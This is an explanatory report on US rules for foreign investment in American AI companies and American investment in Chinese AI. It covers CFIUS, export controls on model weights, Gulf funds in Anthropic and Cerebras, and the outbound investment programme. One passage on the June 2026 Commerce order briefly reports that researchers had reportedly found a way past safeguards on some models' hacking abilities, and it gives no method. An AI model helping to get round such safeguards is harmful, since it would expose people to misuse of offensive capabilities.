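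eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* ties the definition to existing controls, mainly export controls, so an AI model counts as a critical technology only if one of those controls applies to it. The software's function matters more than whether it uses AI. Since 2022, for example, the United States has controlled software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure found in the most advanced processors. A tool like Petrel's could fall under that control, but an ordinary chatbot normally wouldn't. A chatbot's developer may still face review because of the personal data it holds.

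In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed a licence requirement on the unpublished weights of some of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to the Federal Register. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded. But in May 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the Commerce Department had not finished rescinding the rule, which was still in the regulations. This is a problem for investors because the CFIUS test depends on whether an export would require a licence, not on whether anyone enforces the requirement. A cautious lawyer might therefore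 tell a leading developer's foreign investors to file with CFIUS.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department went much further, ordering Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order lasted a few weeks and applied worldwide, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

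Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. It ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The order was about who could use the models, but it may also have affected investors. One of its legal bases was a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The CFIUS definition of critical technologies includes emerging technologies controlled under that section. If the order counted as such a control, both models were critical technologies for 18 days, and a foreign investor who signed a deal for a board seat at Anthropic in that time may have had to file with CFIUS.

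This is an inference from the wording of the two sets of rules, and the question matters only for deals signed in those 18 days. For later deals the earlier definition applies again, because under CFIUS rules, whether a technology counts as critical depends on its status when the parties sign.

The order's legality is also doubtful. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export law. People who send Claude questions receive answers but never see the weights or the code. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export.

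The government could reply that a competitor can collect enough answers to train an imitation. *Harvard Law Review* counters that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order before it ended.

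The same distinction applies to investors. An investor who only uses a developer's chatbot learns no more than any other customer, but one who receives the weights has the model itself. According to *Harvard Law Review*, access to weights probably counts as a release of technology.

### PatientsLikeMe and the deals nobody filed

PatientsLikeMe, a startup in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a website where people with serious illnesses compared symptoms and treatments. In January 2017 it raised about $100 million from a group led by iCarbonX, a Shenzhen company that used AI to analyse health data. iCarbonX became the majority owner. The companies planned to combine patients' own reports with genetic and other biological data.

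Two years later, in April 2019, CNBC reported that CFIUS was forcing iCarbonX to sell its stake in PatientsLikeMe. PatientsLikeMe had to look for a buyer while every bidder knew that its main shareholder had to sell. The American health insurer UnitedHealth bought the company that June for an undisclosed price. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential and published no reasons, but one likely reason is that PatientsLikeMe held the health records of several hundred thousand people.

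CFIUS could have reviewed the PatientsLikeMe deal without its new powers, because a majority stake had always counted as control under the old law. Clearance in early 2017 would have given the startup a safe harbour. Without it, PatientsLikeMe built its plans around an investor that the government could remove at any time.

Officials look for such deals in news reports, commercial databases, public tips and classified reporting. In 2025 they came across thousands of possible cases, looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. In two more cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before receiving a formal request. In 2024 officials looked closely at 98 cases, opened 76 inquiries and requested 12 filings, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

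CFIUS is therefore unlikely to pursue any one small deal, but technology startups seem to attract more than their share of attention. The law firm Cooley (2025) reviewed five years of data on unfiled deals and called Silicon Valley and other technology hubs a "new center of gravity" for national security. Cooley advises many startups, so its cases may overrepresent them.

### The America First policy and the 2025 caseload

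In February 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum called the America First Investment Policy. It promised a "fast track" for investors from allied countries and tighter limits on Chinese investment in sensitive industries, including technology. It also told officials to stop using open-ended mitigation agreements and to prefer conditions that a company can fulfil by a set date.

According to Dechert, the policy also directs officials to consider wider powers over emerging technologies, research facilities, access to American talent, and greenfield investments (businesses that a foreigner builds from scratch). Greenfield investments could matter a good deal in AI. A foreign company that rents an office in San Francisco and hires engineers isn't buying an American business, so CFIUS generally has nothing to review.

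The Treasury launched the Known Investor pilot in 2025 to set up the fast track. Foreign investors in the pilot give officials detailed information about themselves before they have a deal to file. That should save time for funds that invest often, including some of the Gulf funds interested in American AI, but it doesn't exempt anyone from review.

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 the year before. Of these, 140 were declarations, 51 of them mandatory. CFIUS cleared 92 of the declarations, asked for a full notice in 36 cases and reached no conclusion in 11, while the parties withdrew one. The other 207 filings were notices, 114 of which went to an investigation. CFIUS cleared about two-thirds of all filings in the first stage, not counting days lost to funding lapses.

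There were fewer deals than notices, because parties who run out of time often withdraw a notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. Parties did this with 51 notices in 2025. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) calculates that almost a quarter of notices since 2022 have run past 90 days and ended in refiling. A startup can use the 90-day limit for planning, but its review may take longer.

Refiling also distorts the ranking of countries. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but when CFIUS counted each deal once, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most. Twenty filings involving critical technology companies had Japanese investors, and eight had Chinese ones. Congress wrote the law with China in mind, but much of CFIUS's work now concerns money from friendly countries. CFIUS sorts companies by standard industry codes, which have no category for AI,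 so its statistics don't show how many of them were AI startups.

In 2025, CFIUS approved 15 cases with conditions, which is what most readers would take "mitigation" to mean. These were about 7% of notices. Fenwick, another law firm, reports that CFIUS imposed measures in 25 transactions. CFIUS gives the same number, but it is counting notices.

Two further agreements dealt with risks that remained after the parties abandoned their deals, and Treasury set conditions by letter for five other abandoned deals. CFIUS also lists temporary measures for two notices during its review. That brings the total to 24, and a similar case in a footnote appears to be the 25th. The total seems to exclude the two deals that the president prohibited.

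Monitoring existing agreements is a bigger job for CFIUS than making new ones. At the end of 2025, it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its member agencies had made 40 site visits during the year. Fenwick notes that visits fell steeply and that CFIUS imposed no fines, even where it found violations. In two of those cases, parties had broken the mandatory filing rules.

### What venture investors object to

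American venture investors broadly accepted the aim of the 2018 law but worried about how it would affect small companies. Wilson Sonsini, which represents many startups, calls a CFIUS review "expensive, lengthy, and potentially deal-killing". Because startups need cash quickly, founders with two similar offers have a reason to take the American one, even if the foreign investor is harmless and would be more useful.

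The licence test also creates work for startups. A startup that has never sold anything abroad must find out how export rules classify its product, then check the result for every foreign investor who wants special rights. Encryption added to the problem, because most modern software contains some and it can bring a product under export controls by itself. The Treasury responded by exempting the parties from filing if the product qualifies for the standard licence exception for encryption, which spares many ordinary software companies.

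Other exemptions depend on who is investing. Funds with American managers don't have to file merely because some of their money is foreign, as long as the foreign investors stay passive. Certain investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom don't have to file either, and CFIUS can review their stakes only if they gain control. A foreign investor that holds its stake through a company with a Pentagon-approved ownership agreement and a valid security clearance is also exempt from the compulsory technology filing.

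The exemption for passive limited partners mattered most to the industry, because American funds raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy families all over the world. But it doesn't guarantee that those partners stay anonymous. CFIUS can ask an investor who its limited partners are, and according to LexBlog, the parties have only three days to answer, or two if they filed a declaration. A fund that has promised its backers confidentiality needs to work out what it can disclose before it files.

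Critics think the exemption is too generous. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, examined Chinese investors' stakes in American private equity and venture funds, including those of the sovereign wealth fund China Investment Corporation. It argued that such stakes bring both access to technology and "tremendous influence", although CFIUS doesn't review them. The America First policy welcomed passive investment from all foreigners, in line with the industry's position.

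The rules address the obvious dangers by denying the exemption to a limited partner who gets technical information or a say in decisions. They are less suited to the kind of influence that concerns FDD. A general partner who hopes a large backer will invest in the next fund has good reason to return its calls, make introductions and discuss which startups look promising. None of that has to appear in a contract, and CFIUS would learn of it only if someone reported it.

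## Gulf state money in American AI companies

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are military partners of the United States that also do a lot of business with China. No American rule bars their investors from AI companies, but those investors don't get the exemption that CFIUS gives certain British and Australian investors. Officials therefore decide case by case, and AI companies have often decided first whether to take the money.

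### Rain AI

Rain AI, a Silicon Valley startup that designs AI chips modelled on the brain, raised $25 million in 2022. Prosperity7, the venture capital arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, was one of the lead investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also backed the company. The Biden administration made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review, according to Reuters' *US compels Saudi fund to exit Altman-backed AI chip startup* (2023), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investment firm, bought the shares, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

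Prosperity7 probably agreed to sell after CFIUS objected, since no president announced an order to sell. CFIUS wouldn't comment, and neither the companies nor Altman replied to Bloomberg's questions.

The reasons also have to be inferred. A lead investor usually gets a board seat or access to information, either of which could have brought the stake under review. The round was tiny by AI industry standards, but that evidently did not protect Prosperity7. BNN Bloomberg pointed to Saudi Arabia's growing ties with China, which had signed a currency swap worth about $7 billion with the kingdom that month. Prosperity7 later invested in Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese model developer, in 2024.

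### Microsoft and G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, showed how a Gulf investor could become acceptable to American politicians. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. G42 had worked closely with the Chinese company Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies, which worried members of Congress. In early 2024 it began to pull out of those investments. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, said he was glad to see G42 reduce its exposure to Chinese companies, according to NBC Miami.

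Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. To get the investment cleared, G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the United States, according to AGBI (2025). EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* adds that G42 agreed to sell its Chinese investments.

The American government set these conditions, but CFIUS probably did not impose them, because an American company was buying into a foreign one. Washington had leverage largely because G42's plans depended on the most advanced AI chips, which companies have needed an American licence to export to the UAE since 2023.

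The arrangement loosened G42's ties to China somewhat. However, it bound only G42, and the Emirati state still trades with China and can invest there through other funds. American officials also find it harder to check on a company in Abu Dhabi than on one in California.

### Cerebras and its largest customer

A few weeks after the Microsoft deal, G42 agreed to buy more of Cerebras, a California company that makes AI chips. G42 had bought about 1% of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021, and it supplied 83% of the company's revenue in 2023. According to Cerebras's 2024 prospectus, G42 would buy 22.9 million shares at $14.66 each, for a total of $335 million. If it also ordered more than $500 million worth of computers, it could buy additional shares, worth up to a tenth of the order, at a 17.5% discount.

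Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS voluntarily. They then changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, argued that such shares needed no review, and in September 2024 asked to withdraw their notice. AGBI reported that CFIUS was still considering the request in March 2025. On March 31, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

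Formally, then, the companies themselves proposed the non-voting shares. CFIUS may have privately hinted that it wanted them, or asked for other conditions.

G42 seems never to have bought the shares, even after it was free to. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists only 5.8 million shares sold in that round, all between July and September 2024, months before the CFIUS clearance. G42's deadline was April 15, 2025, two weeks after the clearance. In the second quarter of 2025, Cerebras ended a contract to sell shares of the same series and booked a $363 million gain because it no longer had to sell shares at a price far below their value.

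Neither G42 nor Cerebras has explained why G42's $335 million purchase of Cerebras shares fell through. In September 2025, Cerebras sold shares to other investors for $36.23 each, about two and a half times what G42 would have paid. When Cerebras listed on the stock market in May 2026 at $185 a share, G42's stake would have been worth about $4.2 billion.

Accounts differ on whether G42 kept its older 1% stake in Cerebras. In December 2025, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* said G42 was no longer listed as an investor, and Reuters reported the same but couldn't learn the reason. Five months later, The Circuit's *Cerebras raises $5.5B ahead of Nasdaq debut in landmark IPO* predicted that G42 would profit from the stake. All three reports could be right, because a prospectus has to name only shareholders with more than 5%.

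The CFIUS review also delayed Cerebras's plans to go public, but it can account for only the first six of the roughly 20 months between the company's first filing, in September 2024, and its listing. Cerebras withdrew its application in October 2025 without giving a specific reason, according to Verdict. It had just raised $1.1 billion privately and had less need of a listing.

### Who could buy FTX's Anthropic shares

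Anthropic, rather than CFIUS, reportedly excluded Saudi buyers from the sale of FTX's stake in the company. Anthropic's executives cited national security, according to a CNBC report quoted by The Block. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had bought about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million before collapsing. In early 2024 its bankruptcy managers set out to sell the shares and repay customers. Anthropic's founders weren't running the sale, but they had the right to reject a buyer, The Decoder noted.

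The largest buyer of FTX's Anthropic shares was ATIC Third International Investment, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. It paid $500 million for 16.7 million shares, according to Data Center Dynamics. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. About two dozen investors together bought two-thirds of FTX's stake for $884 million, and ATIC's purchase amounted to roughly 3% of Anthropic.

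The Anthropic shares reportedly carried no votes, which made a state buyer easier to accept. But a Saudi fund would have had no votes either, so this doesn't explain why an Emirati state fund was acceptable and a Saudi one wasn't. Nor does the form of government, since both countries are monarchies without competitive national elections. Anthropic gave no public explanation. One possible reason is that the UAE's best-known AI company was visibly withdrawing from China that spring.

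### Amodei's memo

In July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal message obtained by WIRED that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He conceded that the decision would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

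Amodei argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying among the leading developers would be much harder without some of it. Anthropic went on to raise a similar amount, $108 billion, from all investors combined in its next three rounds.

The American Bazaar reported that Amodei also limited Anthropic to seeking a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", meaning one that gave the investor no say in the company. He saw that a fund might still have some soft power over the company if the company hoped it would invest again.

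The memo is hard to reconcile with Amodei's earlier position that democracies should set the terms for powerful AI. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* called it a major reversal and grouped Anthropic with other companies that had dropped their principles while competing for funding. A more charitable reading is that Amodei had always worried most about authoritarian states controlling AI, and thought they could profit from it without controlling it. That reading works only if their investments don't lead to control.

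### What the Gulf funds now own

Two months after the memo, the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund with more than $580 billion, bought into Anthropic. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, followed in February 2026, co-leading Anthropic's $30 billion round (Anthropic, 2026). MGX already backed OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now the AI division of SpaceX, according to EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic*.

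| Investor | Company | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | 16.7 million shares from FTX for $500 million, 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Part of the rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Part of the rounds of February and May 2026 |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | OpenAI and xAI | Shares in both companies by February 2026 |

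Zawya describes Qatar's three purchases. Anthropic lists MGX among the significant investors in its May round, and an Emirati group also joined OpenAI's round in autumn 2026.

How much each fund paid is mostly secret. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to invest hundreds of millions of dollars shortly before the February round. Even $900 million would have bought only about 0.24% of Anthropic at its $380 billion valuation, and would have been 3% of the money raised. This suggests that MGX's investment was useful to Anthropic but that Anthropic did not depend on it. Qatar may have paid more than MGX.

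Anthropic's announcements mention no board seat or other special right for either fund. The voting structure that Anthropic proposed in November 2026 would also leave little room for influence through votes.

### What non-voting shares change

A non-voting share gives its owner the same portion of the profits as any other share, but no vote in shareholder elections. Cerebras has a class of these shares, called Class N, which it also uses for other investors. OpenAI, for example, has the right to acquire up to 33.4 million of them as it buys computing power. A Class N share normally becomes an ordinary share with one vote when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the first owner can sell at the full market price and loses very little money by not having a vote.

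Non-voting shares make it harder to argue in a CFIUS review that an investor controls the company. They also keep a foreign state's fund below the threshold for mandatory filing, which is based on voting shares. A fund that bought 30% of a startup in non-voting shares would count as holding 0%.

Taking non-voting shares doesn't always exempt a foreign investor from CFIUS review, because the investor's other rights can still bring the stake under review. G42 could have held no votes in Cerebras and still faced a review if the deal had entitled it to unpublished chip designs. That may be why CFIUS took six months to consider the switch to non-voting shares, which the companies said put the deal outside its powers.

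An investor with a fraction of 1% of a company has little power to demand special rights. If it gets none, CFIUS generally has no grounds to review the deal, even when the investor is a foreign government. Amodei's "purely financial" limit was meant to protect Anthropic's independence, but it also roughly matches the limit of CFIUS's authority. Gulf funds that want more than a purely financial stake can use the Known Investor pilot to give officials their details in advance.

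### The arguments over taking the money

Supporters of Gulf investment usually start by pointing to the amount of money available, as Amodei did. OpenAI's trouble finding buyers for its autumn 2026 round suggests that even the best-known developers can't count on unlimited money from elsewhere. MGX aims to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects, according to UAE Perspectives, a promotional publication that expects the money to speed up AI development and benefit both countries. Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, thanked the leaders of G42 and the UAE for supporting American AI companies when his company's review ended.

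Gallagher's comment on G42 also points to a strategic case for accepting Gulf money. Gulf states can choose between American and Chinese technology. If the United States offers them chips and a share in its AI companies, it can ask them to drop Huawei in return, as it did with G42. An investor with billions of dollars in American developers also has something to lose if it is caught passing their secrets to Beijing. If Washington turned the money away, some of it would probably go to Chinese companies.

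According to Reuters, American officials have worried about the opposite result, that Gulf companies could give China access to advanced American technology. Both views assume that the Gulf states will respond to incentives. They differ on whether anyone would notice if a fund bought American shares and kept its ties to China. In G42's case there was a signed agreement to enforce, but a fund that buys a small stake in Anthropic without special rights may not have promised the American government anything.

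Objections to the owners themselves are harder to address by placing conditions on their investments. Futurism complained that the profits go to authoritarian rulers, which was also the part of the decision that Amodei openly regretted. Removing the rulers' voting rights doesn't change who receives the profits. CFIUS reviews investments for national security, not the character of foreign governments, so the companies have to decide whether to accept the money.

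Critics also fear that the investors will gain leverage over developers. The Gulf funds' shares give them little leverage, but a company can also come to depend on a state as a customer. In 2025 Cerebras got 86% of its revenue from two Emirati customers, 62% from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and 24% from G42, according to Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. That is about $440 million, more than G42 would have paid for its Cerebras shares. Futurum called Cerebras "functionally a captive hardware supplier" to a state's AI programme. A customer of that size can ask for product changes or earlier delivery without owning any shares, and CFIUS has no power over ordinary sales. Cerebras has since signed a contract with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, which should make it much less dependent on Abu Dhabi.

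Gulf money may also have reached the people who oversee the screening. Days before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his family's cryptocurrency company sold a large stake to investors linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, and a few months later the UAE gained access to advanced American AI chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). This sequence doesn't prove that the sale influenced the chip decision. But the president has the final say in any case that CFIUS can't resolve, including one about a fund that Tahnoon chairs, and CFIUS has no procedure for reviewing whether a foreign investment in the president's family business might sway him.

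## American limits on funding advanced AI in China

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in American companies, and since January 2025 the United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies. An American venture fund that wants shares in a Chinese AI developer may have to report the deal to the Treasury or turn it down.

A foreign buyer can file with CFIUS and get a safe harbour, but the Treasury doesn't clear outbound deals in advance. American investors have to decide for themselves whether a deal is allowed, and they risk a penalty if they get it wrong.

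### From executive order to law

President Biden started the outbound programme on August 9, 2023, with Executive Order 14105. The order declared a national emergency over countries that develop sensitive technology for military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking purposes. It required the Treasury to write rules for American investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. China, including Hong Kong and Macau, was the only country the order listed.

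The U.S. Treasury finished its rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), after 15 months and two rounds of public comment. It took effect on January 2, 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the programme the first attempt by a Western democracy to control outbound investment for national security reasons.

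President Trump ordered a review of the programme soon after taking office, with recommendations due by April 1, 2025. More than six months after that deadline, senators complained in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that the Treasury had given Congress no report and proposed no new rules.

Congress then wrote the programme into law through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which passed on December 18, 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. Until then the programme had rested on the national emergency, which a later president could have let lapse. The Act added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which fly at five times the speed of sound or more, to the list of technologies. It also added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands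 Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025). Adding these countries changes little in practice, because sanctions already rule out most American investment in them.

On October 22, 2026, the U.S. Treasury proposed new rules under the Act in its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*. Comments are due on December 7, and the Act requires a final version by March 13, 2027. The 2025 rule stays in force until the new rules take effect.

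### Who has to obey the 2025 rule

The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to companies organised under American law, and to anyone in the United States. An American company must also take all reasonable steps to stop the foreign companies it controls from making forbidden investments. An American partner at a Singapore fund may not knowingly direct a deal that would be illegal for an American, and so must stay out of the decision.

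A company counts as Chinese if it has its legal home, headquarters or principal place of business in China, or if Chinese owners hold at least half of it. A company outside China also counts if it has a stake in a restricted Chinese business, or a seat on its board, and that business accounts for more than half of the company's revenue, profit or spending. Without this second test, an investor could avoid the rule by buying shares in a Cayman Islands parent company, a structure many Chinese startups use to raise foreign money.

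The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that can turn into shares, joint ventures and new businesses that Americans set up in China. It exempts publicly traded shares as long as the buyer gets no unusual rights. An American can therefore buy shares in Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, on the New York Stock Exchange, but may be unable to fund a small private company doing similar work.

The rule also has an exemption for limited partners. Under it, an American endowment can put up to $2 million into a foreign venture fund. It can put in more if the fund agrees by contract not to use the endowment's money for restricted deals. The fund could still use other investors' money to back a Chinese AI developer.

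If a deal is merely reportable, the investor must notify the Treasury no later than 30 days after closing but doesn't need its approval.

### The computing thresholds

Under the 2025 rule, according to a chart by the law firm Pillsbury, Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI exclusively designed, or intended, for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. They also may not invest in a Chinese company that develops a model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, whatever its purpose. The limit is 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because such models could help design dangerous pathogens.

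Below those limits, an investor must report the deal if the company's model took more than 10^23 operations to train. The investor must also report it, however much computing the training took, if the model has certain uses, including cybersecurity, digital forensics and the control of robots. The programme does not cover investments in other AI developers.

A common estimate of the computing used to train a model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to improve it.

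A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations. That is 90 times the reporting threshold but 10% short of the general ban. Small changes to the recipe move it across a line:

| Model | Training operations | American investment under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 | Unrestricted, unless the model has a listed use |
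| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 | Allowed but reportable, unless it has a forbidden use |
| The same, trained mainly on biological sequences | 9 × 10^24 | Forbidden |
| 100 billion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 | Forbidden |

The ban on large models was less strict than it may sound. DeepSeek's V3, which appeared a week before the rule took effect, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. On computing alone, an American fund could have bought shares in the best-known Chinese developer and told the Treasury a month later. (DeepSeek wasn't taking outside money at the time.)

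Thresholds are also hard for investors to apply because developers don't always publish how they trained a model. Under the rule, investors are expected to ask the company, seek contractual promises from it, and check its answers against public information. An investor who avoids finding out can still be liable.

### Benchmark's investment in Manus

The first well-known test of the rule came within months. In May 2025, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that officials were reviewing a $75 million funding round in Manus led by the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a market and writing up the results. According to Proskauer, another law firm, the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new restrictions covered the investment.

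It wasn't obvious whether the American limits covered investment in Manus, which built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The computing thresholds are hard to apply to a startup that hasn't trained a large model itself, and a general-purpose office assistant isn't on the list of restricted uses.

It was also unclear whether Manus was still a Chinese company, because its founders had started in China but it had moved its base to Singapore. *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), from Rhodium Group, a firm that studies the Chinese economy, says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move.

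No outcome has become public. Manus later sold itself to Meta, and the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale.

### What the October 2026 proposal would change

The proposal would drop the thresholds and bar Americans from making a covered investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, regardless of how much computing it used or what the system is for. The proposal uses the term "super intelligence" or "SI" for these systems because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The ban covers ordinary software, although the new name suggests that it applies only to the most powerful models.

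| | 2025 rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | China, including Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Forbidden AI investments | Companies with military, intelligence or surveillance systems, or models above 10^25 operations (10^24 for biological data) | Companies that develop any AI system |
| Reportable AI investments | Companies with certain other uses, or models above 10^23 operations | None |
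| Investments in other AI developers | Unrestricted | Forbidden |

The proposal also names Venezuela under Maduro, but the Treasury considers that his government no longer exists. The ban would cover all four models in the earlier table, including the one with 10 billion parameters.

The definition of a developer would also become much wider. It would include companies that extend someone else's model, for example by building an agent on it, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Robots and self-driving cars that use AI would count as AI systems. The only explicit exception is for companies that use a system bought from outside internally and don't sell the result. Holland & Knight expects the ban to reach most China-based companies with an AI-enabled product.

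The Treasury's explanation is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models", and that uses have become harder to separate. This has some merit, because a developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or improve results by letting a model reason for longer, and neither shows up properly in a count of training operations. But just because advanced models are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones doesn't mean that a company selling translation software is as dangerous as one building a frontier model.

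The COINS Act lets the Treasury set technical limits for both forbidden and reportable AI investments, as National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out. Congress did not ask for a flat ban. The Treasury has invited suggestions for other ways to achieve the same aim, so the final rule may be narrower.

Both doubts about Manus would largely disappear. Building an agent on another company's model would count as AI development. A company's principal place of business would include the place where it does most of its work, not just where its managers are based. Rhodium thinks this change is probably meant to prevent another case like Manus. A company would also be covered if a Chinese citizen could direct its management through a contract or other arrangement, so a startup could move its whole staff to Singapore and still be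 off limits because of who runs it.

Under the proposal, American investors could ask the Treasury whether a planned deal is forbidden, but the answer wouldn't be binding and officials could decline to give one. The proposal exempts deals of up to $50,000 only if they are reportable, which makes the exemption useless for AI.

Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The Treasury could also force the investor to sell. The current rule allows criminal prosecution, but the proposal drops it, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

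The Treasury has already punished a small violation, fining an American company $200,000 for a subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) dates the fine to July 2026, while A&O Shearman's *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) says the Treasury announced the programme's first civil penalty on October 7. Under the Treasury's proposed rule, the investment itself would have been illegal.

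Reports under the 2025 rule were supposed to show officials which Chinese developers Americans were funding, and the Treasury planned to use them when deciding what else to restrict. A flat ban would end those reports for AI because it would leave no reportable category of AI investment.

### How much American money went into Chinese AI

Between 2015 and 2021, before the restrictions, American investors took part in 401 of 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies, or about 17%. Those 401 deals were worth $40.2 billion, or 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in that period. These figures come from the most detailed count, *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

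The 37% figure counts the full value of every round that an American joined, the same flaw as in the Pentagon study's figures for Chinese money in American startups. The true American share was lower, but these data don't show by how much. The gap between 17% of deals and 37% of the money suggests that Americans tended to join the larger rounds.

American investors were leaving China before Biden signed his order. Reuters, citing the data company PitchBook, reported that American venture investment in China fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. These figures cover startups in all industries, so they are only a rough guide to AI. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies and the expectation of American restrictions probably both contributed to the drop. In June 2023, two months before the order, Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful American venture firms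 in China, announced it would split off its Chinese business.

The number of reports to the Treasury is the nearest thing to an official count of deals since the rule took effect. The Treasury had expected 318 a year, or about 560 in the first 21 months, but received roughly 100, covering both semiconductors and AI. Perhaps American investors had mostly stopped looking at China by then. But some may have chosen deals outside the rule, and others may not have reported, as the fine suggests. The reports also leave out deals that Americans turned down because of the ban.

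### What American investors add, and what China can replace

The Treasury argued in 2024 that American investment often brings "intangible benefits" as well as money, such as help with management, introductions to skilled staff and access to markets. Export controls don't cover most of these benefits, since a venture capitalist who recommends a good head of engineering isn't exporting any technology. If American investors provided only money, the case for the rule would be fairly weak, because money from other investors would be just as useful.

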